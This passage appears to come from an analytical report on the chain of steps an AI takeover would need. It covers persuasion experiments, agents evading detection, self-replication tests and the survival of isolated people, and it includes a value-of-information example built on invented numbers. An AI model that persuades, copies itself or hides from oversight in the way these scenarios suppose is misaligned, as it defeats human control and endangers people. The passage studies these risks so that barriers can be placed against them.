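Even the better-supported rows give the probability of a link under ordinary conditions, but the chain rule requires its probability given that the earlier links have happened. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had no reason to think that the system talking to them was dangerous. If AI had already attacked people, many would refuse to listen to it, so the experiment could overstate AI's influence at that stage. It could also understate that influence, because a system that had got that far would probably be more capable than the ones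 in the experiment. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

A takeover would also need one system, or a group of cooperating ones, to complete all the links in sequence without being caught. The agents in METR's report, the systems that raised donations and the models that passed replication tests were different systems doing different jobs. Researchers could test part of this sequence by giving an agent a simulated task that requires persuasion, copying and concealment, and recording where it fails. If most attempts failed at the same step, that step would be a good place for a barrier.

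Engineers can study the link on human maintainers directly, and an example shows how much an answer could be worth. Suppose the analyst whose estimate is 10% sees a 20% chance that by 2030 machines will run a power station for a year without human help. If that happens, the analyst will raise the estimate to 20%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 7.5%. With these invented numbers, the question is worth 3.7% of the maximum, about as much as the top-ranked 2030 question in the conditional trees. It would be worth much less to someone who already felt sure of the answer.

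Research on isolated survivors has more limited potential. Surveys of food stores, local energy and contact with the outside world could show how many people would survive a collapse that nobody was directing. That would improve the estimates for nuclear war and for the accumulating disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes, but it would help less with an AI that was searching for survivors.
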